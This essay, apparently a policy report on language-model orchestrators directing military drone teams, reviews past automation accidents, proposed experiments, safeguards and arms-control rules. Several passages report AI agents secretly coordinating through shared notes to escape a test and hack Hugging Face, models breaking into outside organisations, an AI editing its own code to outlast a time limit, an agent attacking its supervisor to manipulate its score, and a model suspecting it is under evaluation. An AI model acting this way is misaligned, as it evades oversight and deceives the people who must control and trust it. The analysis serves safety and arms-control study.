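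The organisers would then introduce the same events in every game: a lost radio link, a false sighting, a drone that drifts over the line, and a patrol boat that stops short as a sign of restraint. Fixed rules, not a language model, would determine where the drones went and what the radar detected. The available actions would include waiting, withdrawing, asking for more information and calling the other side. The opposing team would see only what its own sensors detected and would rate how threatening each action looked. Researchers could compare those ratings with what the commander had intended, trace each mismatch to the message that caused it, and count how often the team completed its mission. Running each game with and without a deadline would separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario, which Payne's design could not do.

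The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 5 per cent of games with a single agent ended in a serious clash and an orchestrator doubled that to 10 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance would require about 435 games with each structure. Officers could not play that many, so a model would have to play the opponent in most of them. A smaller set would be played against people to check whether they and the model treat the same actions as threatening.

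## What earlier accidents with automated systems show

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the closest thing to field evidence is the record of failures in older automated systems. None of them used an orchestrator built on a language model, but each had a fault that could also occur in the strait, such as a mislabeled radar contact or a machine still following old instructions. How each accident ended matters as much as its cause, because an orchestrated force may not have the same way of stopping.

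### Friendly aircraft with the wrong label

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects and can launch interceptor missiles at them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, though they could protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

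On 23 March a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether the fast-approaching dot was an Iraqi missile or a bomber returning from Baghdad, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). In early April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

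The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses:

- The radio system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this.
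- Patriot batteries shared little information with radar aircraft and warships. A battery could be "very much alone", with only its battalion headquarters to talk to, and sometimes even that link was weak.
- The batteries worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in this 30-day campaign the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 allied flights. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a low error rate, about one in 20,000, yet real missiles were so rare that two of the 11 targets in the board's account, nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft. Similarly, if the reconnaissance agent in the strait assesses 20,000 contacts and only one is a real attack, an error rate of one in 20,000 would produce about one false alarm, so any given alarm would be about as likely to be false as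 true.

An orchestrator could help with the second weakness, since its purpose is to combine information from separate units. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. An orchestrator that took this control into account could have alerted every battery that a fast-moving radar contact was probably an ally. If it had instead accepted the label "missile" from one radar, it would have passed the mistake to every battery.

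Nothing stopped either interceptor once it was in the air. The American military later barred crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The shootdowns did not lead to escalation, because the victims were allies and Britain had no reason to suspect that the United States had killed British airmen deliberately. In the strait, a mislabelled aircraft could belong to the other side.

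### An alarm that an officer doubted

Twenty years earlier, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, also had to decide quickly whether to trust a machine. No official Soviet report is public, and most of what is known comes from interviews Petrov gave many years later.

Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of 25 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Chatham House, a London research institute, says the Soviet Union had eight to ten minutes to respond. Petrov's checks of the system kept confirming the launch. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he remembered that he and his colleagues spent the first 15 seconds in shock, and he judged the alarm to be false in less than five minutes. It became clear that he was right 15 to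 20 minutes later.

Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm, though he called his decision a gut feeling. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he could not find the missiles' exhaust trails, and he knew that the system had flaws. Soviet ground radars, which look for missiles rising above the horizon, also detected nothing. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to one satellite that had registered sunlight on cloud tops as launches, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

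Petrov's judgement was one of several checks on a Soviet launch, so the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes too far. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and there were at least three levels of command above his. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would very probably have waited for actual explosions.

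Official American documents describe similar false alarms. On 9 November 1979, an exercise tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into the US warning system. On 3 June 1980, a general called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at 2.26 a.m. to report 220 incoming missiles, then called again to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from informing the president when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles. The false alarm was caused by a failed computer chip. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* adds that the false warnings of those years led bomber and missile forces to take steps towards readiness. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leaders complained to Washington of "extreme danger".

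In all three cases, a second source of evidence that did not share the fault helped to expose it. An orchestrated system could have the same protection if its commander can consult a sensor that the orchestrator doesn't use in its own assessment. A greater problem is that the orchestrator's summary can leave out details that would make a commander doubt a warning. Petrov grew suspicious because of the small number of missiles and the missing trails. An orchestrator that condensed the same data into "missile attack, high confidence" would have removed most of his reasons for doubt. The strait's standing orders allow jamming without approval, so no person would assess the warning before the system started jamming.

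People under pressure aren't always so calm. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. Washington had warned Moscow about the practice charges, but nobody had told the submarine, so its crew lacked vital information, like the drones that missed the noon agreement. The captain, who could not reach Moscow, thought war might already have begun and spoke of attacking with his weapons, which included nuclear torpedoes. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for instructions. According to Chatham House, two senior officers could approve a nuclear torpedo launch on the squadron's other three submarines, but B-59 required three to agree, which gave Arkhipov a veto.

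### Programs that reacted to each other

The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, from which American share prices largely recovered within minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings.

At 2.32 pm, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would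 try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the other programs then tripled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 5,400, although no additional investor wanted to own them.

None of these programs had to malfunction for this to happen. The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, and the selling program followed its instructions. Its designers had assumed that volume showed buyers were present, which was wrong when the volume came from other programs. An orchestrator could make a similar mistake if it treated the number of enemy boats near its drones as a measure of hostility when the boats had come only because of the drones.

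About 13 minutes after the sale began, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds to give other buyers time to enter the market. These buyers could see that the price was low compared with what the companies in the index were worth. According to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange, buyers were offering 1,056.50 when trading resumed, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

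A pause works less well when prices have a real reason to fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short if major news were driving the market. In December 2018 the same exchange imposed several ten-second pauses as trading opened, and prices still fell sharply, according to investingLive's *Statement from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on the ES drop*. The exchange said the fall would have been even sharper without the pauses.

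No exchange could halt both navies' systems in the strait, so each navy could pause only its own orchestrator. Pausing would help if the two systems were only reacting to each other, but the navy would lose time if the other side had really begun an attack. During the crisis, it might not know which was happening. The pause would also have to last minutes rather than seconds to be useful to a commander.

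### One server with old instructions

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had a program whose job closely resembled assigning tasks. This router took each customer's "parent" order, divided it into "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the following sequence:

- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
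- **2005:** Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function.
- **From 27 July 2012:** Technicians installed new code in stages. It reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
- **1 August, from 8.01 am:** An internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled", before the market opened at 9.30. Staff did not act on them.
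- **After the opening:** Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, its trades made up over half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

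One part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In the strait, a supply agent might likewise record that a boat has been recovered while the orchestrator keeps sending others to fetch it. Knight's staff then spread the problem while trying to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started there too. A commander who sees one drone misbehave after a change of plan might similarly order the whole fleet back to the old plan, without realizing that the drone misbehaved because it alone was still following that plan.

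Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have taken effect almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

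People eventually stopped Knight's router. An orchestrator's operators could stop its vehicles only while they had a working link to them. Fuel and travel time would slow a fleet, whereas nothing similar slowed Knight's router. But they would not slow the fleet's jamming, which is a reason to apply a cap directly to the transmitters.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send wrong orders. Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict trouble in a system this fast and interconnected, but the SEC's findings also support his critics, since a second person checking the installation could have prevented the later loss.

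### Agents that worked together unnoticed

Unlike the older accidents, the incidents of 2026 involved language models. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its servers and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The following week, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with safeguards deliberately reduced, and the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

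Two OpenAI employees gave more detail at a security conference in August. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that several agents began working together in May and spent months leaving notes for one another. The agents came to share the goal of reaching the internet to solve their tasks. The researchers running the test did not notice the notes. OpenAI also did not realise that it had set an impossible problem, which the sepsis experiment had done on purpose.

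OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Hugging Face's security staff, helped by agents of their own, had separately detected the intrusion and stopped it on their servers. They were already reconstructing what had happened when OpenAI's team contacted them. Apparently nobody had noticed the months of cooperation that led up to the break-in.

The published accounts describe no orchestrator. The agents used notes to coordinate a joint plan that no human had assigned. Designing a military system as a hierarchy therefore does not ensure that its agents communicate only through the orchestrator. If the jamming agent and the reconnaissance agent can both write to the same maintenance log, they can bypass the orchestrator, and a monitor that reads only the orchestrator's messages would miss the exchange. The incident is weaker evidence about how often this would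 happen, because the test encouraged hacking and a navy would presumably not reduce its safeguards in the same way.

Other laboratories reported escapes from tests that summer. Anthropic said its models had got into the systems of three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further cases on the same day in August (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). These disclosures make it harder to treat escapes as one company's problem, but they are not evidence that agents usually cooperate when they escape.

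Hugging Face's own defenders stopped the damage, and the two companies then investigated together. If agents in the strait went beyond their orders, the other navy might also be the first to notice, but it would have little reason to call and compare records.

### What a handful of accidents can prove

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can show how a failure happens but not how often. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth probably succeeded, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Knight's router normally handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. Automated air defence and trading have both run for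 years with few disasters, so the accidents alone make automation look far more dangerous than it has been.

Human judgement also failed in the same campaign. In a third friendly-fire incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Replacing software with people would not have removed the confusion in the airspace over Iraq.

The good record is only partly reassuring, because most of those years were quiet and the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft within weeks of the start of a war. Orchestrators have no public record in a crisis, and building a convincing one would take a long time because a navy may see only a few days of real crisis in a decade. Even if a system ran for 1,000 days without a serious accident, we couldn't rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, a daily risk of about one in 330. At that rate, the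 chance of an accident within a year would be about two in three.

Nobody knows how many near misses are missing from the record. Chatham House warns that the known nuclear incidents may be all of them or only a small part, and the Petrov incident stayed secret until the early 1990s. The companies that build AI agents have more logs to search. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Armed forces are likely to be less open about their own incidents. The record also rarely includes accidents that an automated system prevented, so it could understate the benefits of these systems as well as their dangers.

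The older systems differed from a language-model orchestrator mainly in that they followed fixed rules. Investigators could trace Knight's losses to one missed server and Petrov's alarm to sunlight on clouds, and engineers could then correct the code. When a language model misjudges a situation, there may be no line of code to correct. But fixed rules also contributed to the earlier failures. The Patriot's software could not take into account that Iraq's air force was not flying, and Knight's router could not use the 97 e-mails. A well-designed orchestrator might have used both pieces of information.

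## What experts conclude and which safeguards they propose

Experts have to judge orchestrators largely from evidence about other systems. They mostly agree on the dangers but disagree about how soon agents will matter in war and whether armed forces can still choose not to depend on them.

### How soon agents will matter

Rickli and Knappe reviewed published tests and military announcements in a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They expect agents to improve decision support, planning and wargames within one to three years of April 2026. They think agents that run weapons from start to finish, and swarms with no central controller, are more than three years away, and they call both highly uncertain. On that timetable, orchestrators could be proposing plans within three years but would not be releasing weapons until later.

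Some of the tests behind the experts' doubts are now old. In one, the best agents in a company staffed entirely by AI completed 25 per cent of their tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

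Rickli and Knappe's concern about reliability is better supported. In the same result, the agent still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Unlike a client who can reject a bad project, a commander cannot take back a drone flight that the other side has already seen. Rickli and Knappe also cite a study of more than 200 cases in which 80 per cent of multi-agent projects failed. That figure shows how hard such teams are to build, but it is weak evidence about the teams that armed forces would field.

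Armed forces don't necessarily wait until a technology is reliable before using it. According to Rickli and Knappe, the US military reportedly used Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude, to help select targets in the war against Iran. The model proposed hundreds of targets in order of importance, and American forces struck about a thousand in the first 24 hours. This was decision support, and the account doesn't describe an orchestrator directing other agents. But it suggests that agents could matter soon even if they are still immature.

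Writers close to the American armed forces are divided. Jensen and Strohmeyer want to redesign staffs around agents. Wilcox and Metcalf, who watched officers defer to a flawed plan, doubt that generative AI can reason about anything unprecedented. In a UNIDIR study, Persi Paoli and colleagues write less about timing than about consequences, including that agents could make flash wars more plausible.

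*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a summer 2025 essay from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, argues that agentic warfare is a choice that law and policy can still shape. It quotes Alex Wang, then head of Scale AI, who predicted that forces with agents would go "from first strike to decisive victory" before weaker opponents understood what was happening. The essay reports no tests, but Wang's prediction supports its concern about escalation, because a weaker state that believed him would have a reason to strike first.

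The SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) finds that many diplomatic discussions in 2025 were still about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns, with little work on concrete remedies. The chapter is based on records of meetings, so it is good evidence of what governments will accept but weak evidence of what AI agents can do.

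### Limits on the orchestrator's authority

The simplest safeguard is to restrict what the orchestrator can do, so that less depends on its judgement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A navy could apply these limits to jamming in the strait. The orchestrator might be allowed to jam radars that guide weapons but never early-warning radars, for at most ten minutes at a time, within 20 kilometres of its own drones, and at most three times a day.

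Such limits cause no delay as long as the orchestrator stays within them. They work best when built into software outside the language model, as Sahoo proposes, or into the transmitter itself. In Paul and Nandy's tests on a financial system, fixed limits on each agent's tools were one of four defences that together stopped most attacks. No one has published a test of such limits on a military orchestrator in a crisis.

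Under the draft, a system must also not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human involvement. This rule is hard to apply to an orchestrator, which revises its plan after every report. For example, moving a drone from three kilometres to 300 metres from a patrol boat may look minor on a map, but it is a large change to the boat's crew. A usable rule would have to state how close the drone could move without human involvement.

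Limits that protect civilians may do little to prevent escalation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are unlikely to turn out to be civilian. That reasoning is sound for protecting civilians. But an early-warning radar is military by nature, and disabling one could be among the most dangerous things an orchestrator does. A force therefore also needs a list of restricted targets, based on what the opponent fears losing.

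All these limits reduce the benefit of using agents. Rickli and Knappe argue the same about security, because restricting and monitoring agents removes some of the autonomy that made them attractive. A navy that sets tight limits gets a slower, more predictable system, which it may want in a crisis but not in a war.

### Human approval

The commander in the strait must approve any use of force, and a navy could also require approval for other actions, such as jamming or sailing near a harbour. Approval is only a real check if each person has few enough decisions to consider them properly. An officer who must review 200 options in an hour has 18 seconds for each.

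| Arrangement | Options per officer per hour | Time for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One officer reviews everything | 200 | 18 seconds |
| Five officers share everything | 40 | 90 seconds |
| One officer reviews the riskiest tenth | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Five officers share the riskiest tenth | 4 | 15 minutes |

An officer might be able to read a summary in 18 seconds, but not open the drone footage and look for a man in the water. If a proper check takes two minutes, one officer can do 30 in an hour. The other 170 would take another five hours and 40 minutes, even if nothing new arrived, so the officer will either fall behind or stop checking properly.

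Adding officers allows more time for each request, but each officer then sees only some of the requests. One might approve jamming the coastal radar while another approves sending two boats towards the harbour, and neither would notice that together these look like a raid. The staff could avoid this by grouping requests by place and time, so that one person sees everything planned for the harbour that afternoon.

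If only the riskiest requests go to a person, something has to decide which ones are risky. An orchestrator that rates ten minutes of jamming as routine will not send that request for review. Fixed rules are safer. For example, every action against a radar could need human approval, however harmless the orchestrator rates it.

Recent wars suggest that rates of this order are realistic. At a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a single reviewer would have about 86 seconds for each target, while each member of a team of ten would have more than 14 minutes, so the number of reviewers matters as much as the speed of the software. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target proposed by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.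 The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined each target independently. At that error rate, about 20 of 200 options would be wrong, and an officer who caught half of them would still approve ten.

Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight while doing other tasks. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. When it gave wrong advice that reliable instruments contradicted, they followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. The participants were students and nobody's life was at risk, but they had a reliable instrument showing that the advice was wrong, which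 an approving officer in the strait may not have.

Rickli and Knappe also warn that people who rely on agents for years may lose the skill to take over when the agents fail. The GGE on LAWS asks states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" but does not say how. Militaries could test whether an officer's approval catches errors by planting bad options among the real ones, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. An officer who approves four of ten planted errors is probably approving real ones too. The planted options would have to be disconnected from the vehicles, and each would take up some of the officer's time.

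A navy must also decide what happens when nobody answers the orchestrator's request for approval. If the request lapses, the worst result is often a missed chance to follow a boat. If the orchestrator goes ahead after a minute's silence, an officer who is too busy to answer has in effect approved the action. Defence against an incoming missile is the hard case, because there may be less than a minute to act. A navy could let automatic defences fire within narrow limits and still require a person's answer for everything else, since most of what the orchestrator does in the strait can wait two minutes.

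### Evidence from outside the system

An approving officer needs evidence that the orchestrator did not supply. In He and Yu's simulation, such evidence mattered far more than using different models. For example, before jamming a radar that it believes is guiding missiles, a navy might check a ship's own receiver or satellite images of the missile site.

The delay depends on the source. A receiver can respond in seconds, while a satellite might not pass overhead for hours. The check can also run continuously in the background, slowing the operation only when the two accounts differ. The navy would then need a rule for disagreements. A cautious rule would let the orchestrator keep watching but not jam, approach or prepare a strike until a person had resolved the difference.

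Evidence that appears separate can come from the same source. Rickli and Knappe report that a Russian network of websites, called Pravda, planted so much false material online that AI tools repeated its stories in 33 per cent of the examples researchers assessed. Two models from different companies could therefore repeat the same false claim about the strait because both had drawn on the same websites. They also cite a study in which attackers exploited agents' trust in one another's messages to compromise every multi-agent system tested. A checking agent should not accept a report as true merely because it comes from the orchestrator.

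Naming a safety lead, which helped teams of coding agents, would make one agent responsible for looking for problems. That agent would still need its own sensors, and no one has tested whether such an agent can judge how an opponent will react.

### Lost links and a way to stop

When a drone loses contact, it can hold its position, go home or continue its task. Ordinary drones have had automatic return functions for years, so the technique is well tested. In a team, however, one response does not suit every member. A jammer should stop transmitting when its permission runs out, because silence is unlikely to alarm anyone. A drone can fly home, but a boat in a crowded channel may be safer staying where it is. A team member that stops its task leaves a gap in coverage, and an opponent who learns the rule can create that gap by jamming the link.

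War pushes designers in the opposite direction. Rickli and Knappe describe how jamming in Ukraine has led both sides to give drones more autonomy, including the ability to steer themselves for the last two kilometres to a target. In March 2026, Russian Lancet drones that struck Kyiv were reportedly set up to search for targets and attack "without operator connection". A force that expects jamming has a strong reason to build drones that keep operating after they lose contact, but the same design would be dangerous in the strait on the day of a withdrawal.

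Operators also need a way to halt agents that are still working. The UN draft calls for timely deactivation, or for weapons that can deactivate, neutralise or destroy themselves. Self-destruction makes sense for a munition that might otherwise kill a civilian later, but less so for a boat beside an enemy warship, whose crew could mistake the explosion for an attack.

A stop signal works only on machines that receive it. If each of 20 vehicles has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving a signal, all 20 will receive it only 36 per cent of the time. Repeating the signal helps with ordinary interference but less with deliberate jamming. Reid and colleagues suggest a time limit, which avoids this problem because each vehicle loses its permission to act unless the centre renews it. With a ten-minute limit, no vehicle should continue an old task for more than ten minutes after the last renewal.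 A one-minute limit would stop the fleet sooner, but an enemy could then halt it by jamming renewals for only a minute.

The halt should also not depend on a language model following an instruction to stop. Rickli and Knappe mention an experiment in which an AI system for scientific research, given a time limit, tried to change its own code to run longer. In another, an agent attacked the agent supervising it to manipulate its score. These are single experiments, but they are reason enough to put the stop function in the autopilot and the transmitter's power supply. No public test has yet shown that the whole fleet stops under jamming, and one is needed.

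### Testing the whole system

The ICRC supports the requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" in the UN experts' July 2026 draft. It also wants to keep the requirement that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability is achievable, since software can log every order. Explainability is harder because, as Rickli and Knappe note, current techniques cannot fully explain a language model's behaviour. A strict reading of the requirement might therefore rule out language models in the parts of a weapon system that choose targets, while under a loose reading the model's own explanation of its behaviour would be enough.

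Whole-system tests delay the introduction of an orchestrator without slowing its decisions, but they have to be repeated. The GGE on LAWS would require a legal review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Replacing the language model could well be such a change, even if the drones, weapons and instructions stayed the same. AI companies release new models so often that a model's maker might stop supporting it before a year of testing is over.

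A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Project Ploughshares raised this concern in 2025, and it has since become more serious. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. This makes good test results less reassuring, although it does not show that the model would behave worse in real use. Exercises with real vehicles, ordinary message formats and no announced start would give an orchestrator fewer clues that it was being tested. But they would cost far more than simulations, and a navy could not safely rehearse the most dangerous mistakes beside a real opponent.

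### Agreements between rivals

Rival navies could agree on conduct that each can observe, though they are unlikely to use the neutral test environments that the 2025 SIPRI essay proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1972. The Incidents at Sea Agreement barred their ships from simulating attacks on each other, set out signals for announcing manoeuvres and led to annual meetings between the navies. In 1989 the two countries signed a further agreement that covered dangerous interference with command and control networks, which is close to the problem of jamming in the strait.

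Two states could update these rules for uncrewed systems. They might agree on a minimum distance from crewed vessels, a ban on jamming early-warning radars, and a radio signal for a vehicle that has lost contact with its controllers. Once engineers had written the rules into the orchestrator's limits, following them would take no extra time. Each side could also use its own sensors to check the other's distances and transmissions. A promise to keep a human in control is much harder to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved its route.

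A two-minute hotline call would last as long as 12 rounds of an exchange in which each side responds every ten seconds. The hotline would help only if both orchestrators stopped all but defensive actions as soon as either government opened the line. A state could abuse that rule by calling to gain time, although keeping the pause short and surveillance running would limit the advantage.

The old agreements governed ships with crews, so their record is only indirect evidence of how similar agreements would work for orchestrators. They also depended on two navies that were willing to meet. Project Ploughshares reports that the United States and China have little trust in each other and no binding agreement on military AI. It calls for incident reporting, verification and joint work to reduce risks. Incident reporting may be the easiest to start with, because a state can tell its opponent that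 a drone has strayed without revealing how its software works.

### American rules

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, and it has no separate rules for software that assigns tasks to other machines.

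It does not apply to unarmed platforms, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment do not need the senior review. An orchestrator that only flies surveillance drones and jams radars could therefore avoid the strictest procedure, although those actions are the most likely to cause a misunderstanding in the strait. The exemptions are reasonable for a rule meant to prevent unintended attacks, but they leave this escalation risk unaddressed.

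Policy in 2026 has mostly pushed for faster adoption of AI. The Department of War's January AI strategy, which Rickli and Knappe quote, aims for an "AI-first warfighting force" and makes developing agents for battle management a main focus. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

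Others want to adjust the rules. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for an update, saying that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

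### International rules

The UN experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its definition of lethal autonomous weapons covers any set of weapons and other "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. An earlier draft had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair of the talks said the new wording meant the same thing.

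The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network, one machine may spot a target, another confirm it and a third attack, and their roles can change from hour to hour. Sari thinks the new wording could cover any component that can contribute to such an attack, even one that is not itself a weapon. On that reading, an orchestrator that passes a drone's sighting to armed vehicles would be part of a weapon system, and the drone might be too. States might then have to review both under the laws of war.

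The team in the strait is a borderline case. The commander must approve any use of force, which seems to put the team outside the definition. But the definition depends on what a system can do, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a team whose approval step can be switched off. Jamming alone would probably not meet the definition, because it does not normally kill anyone. The text might therefore apply to an orchestrator because of its weapons, but it has no specific rule for one agent directing others.

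Governments also disagree about the report's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bruun and colleagues write that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider such control an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United States considers it useful guidance. The chair later moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on specific obligations for these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Turkey stated, according to a UN transcript, that the text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. If that view prevails, a commander who approves a week-long mission at its start might satisfy the rule without approving anything the orchestrator does afterwards.

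Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress in the talks. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement at their conference in Geneva on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide later whether it binds them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

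Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the UN talks on AI weapons a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both views are fair because the experts have an agreed text to work from, but armed forces could field several generations of orchestrators before the experts finish.

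Broader talks on military AI have produced only voluntary commitments. At the third Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

States that want binding rules sooner could take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Bruun and colleagues mention both routes, though most states still preferred the existing forum in 2025. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the navies most likely to use orchestrators in a disputed strait. Those navies could still agree on rules for distances, radars and lost drones without first defining an autonomous weapon.
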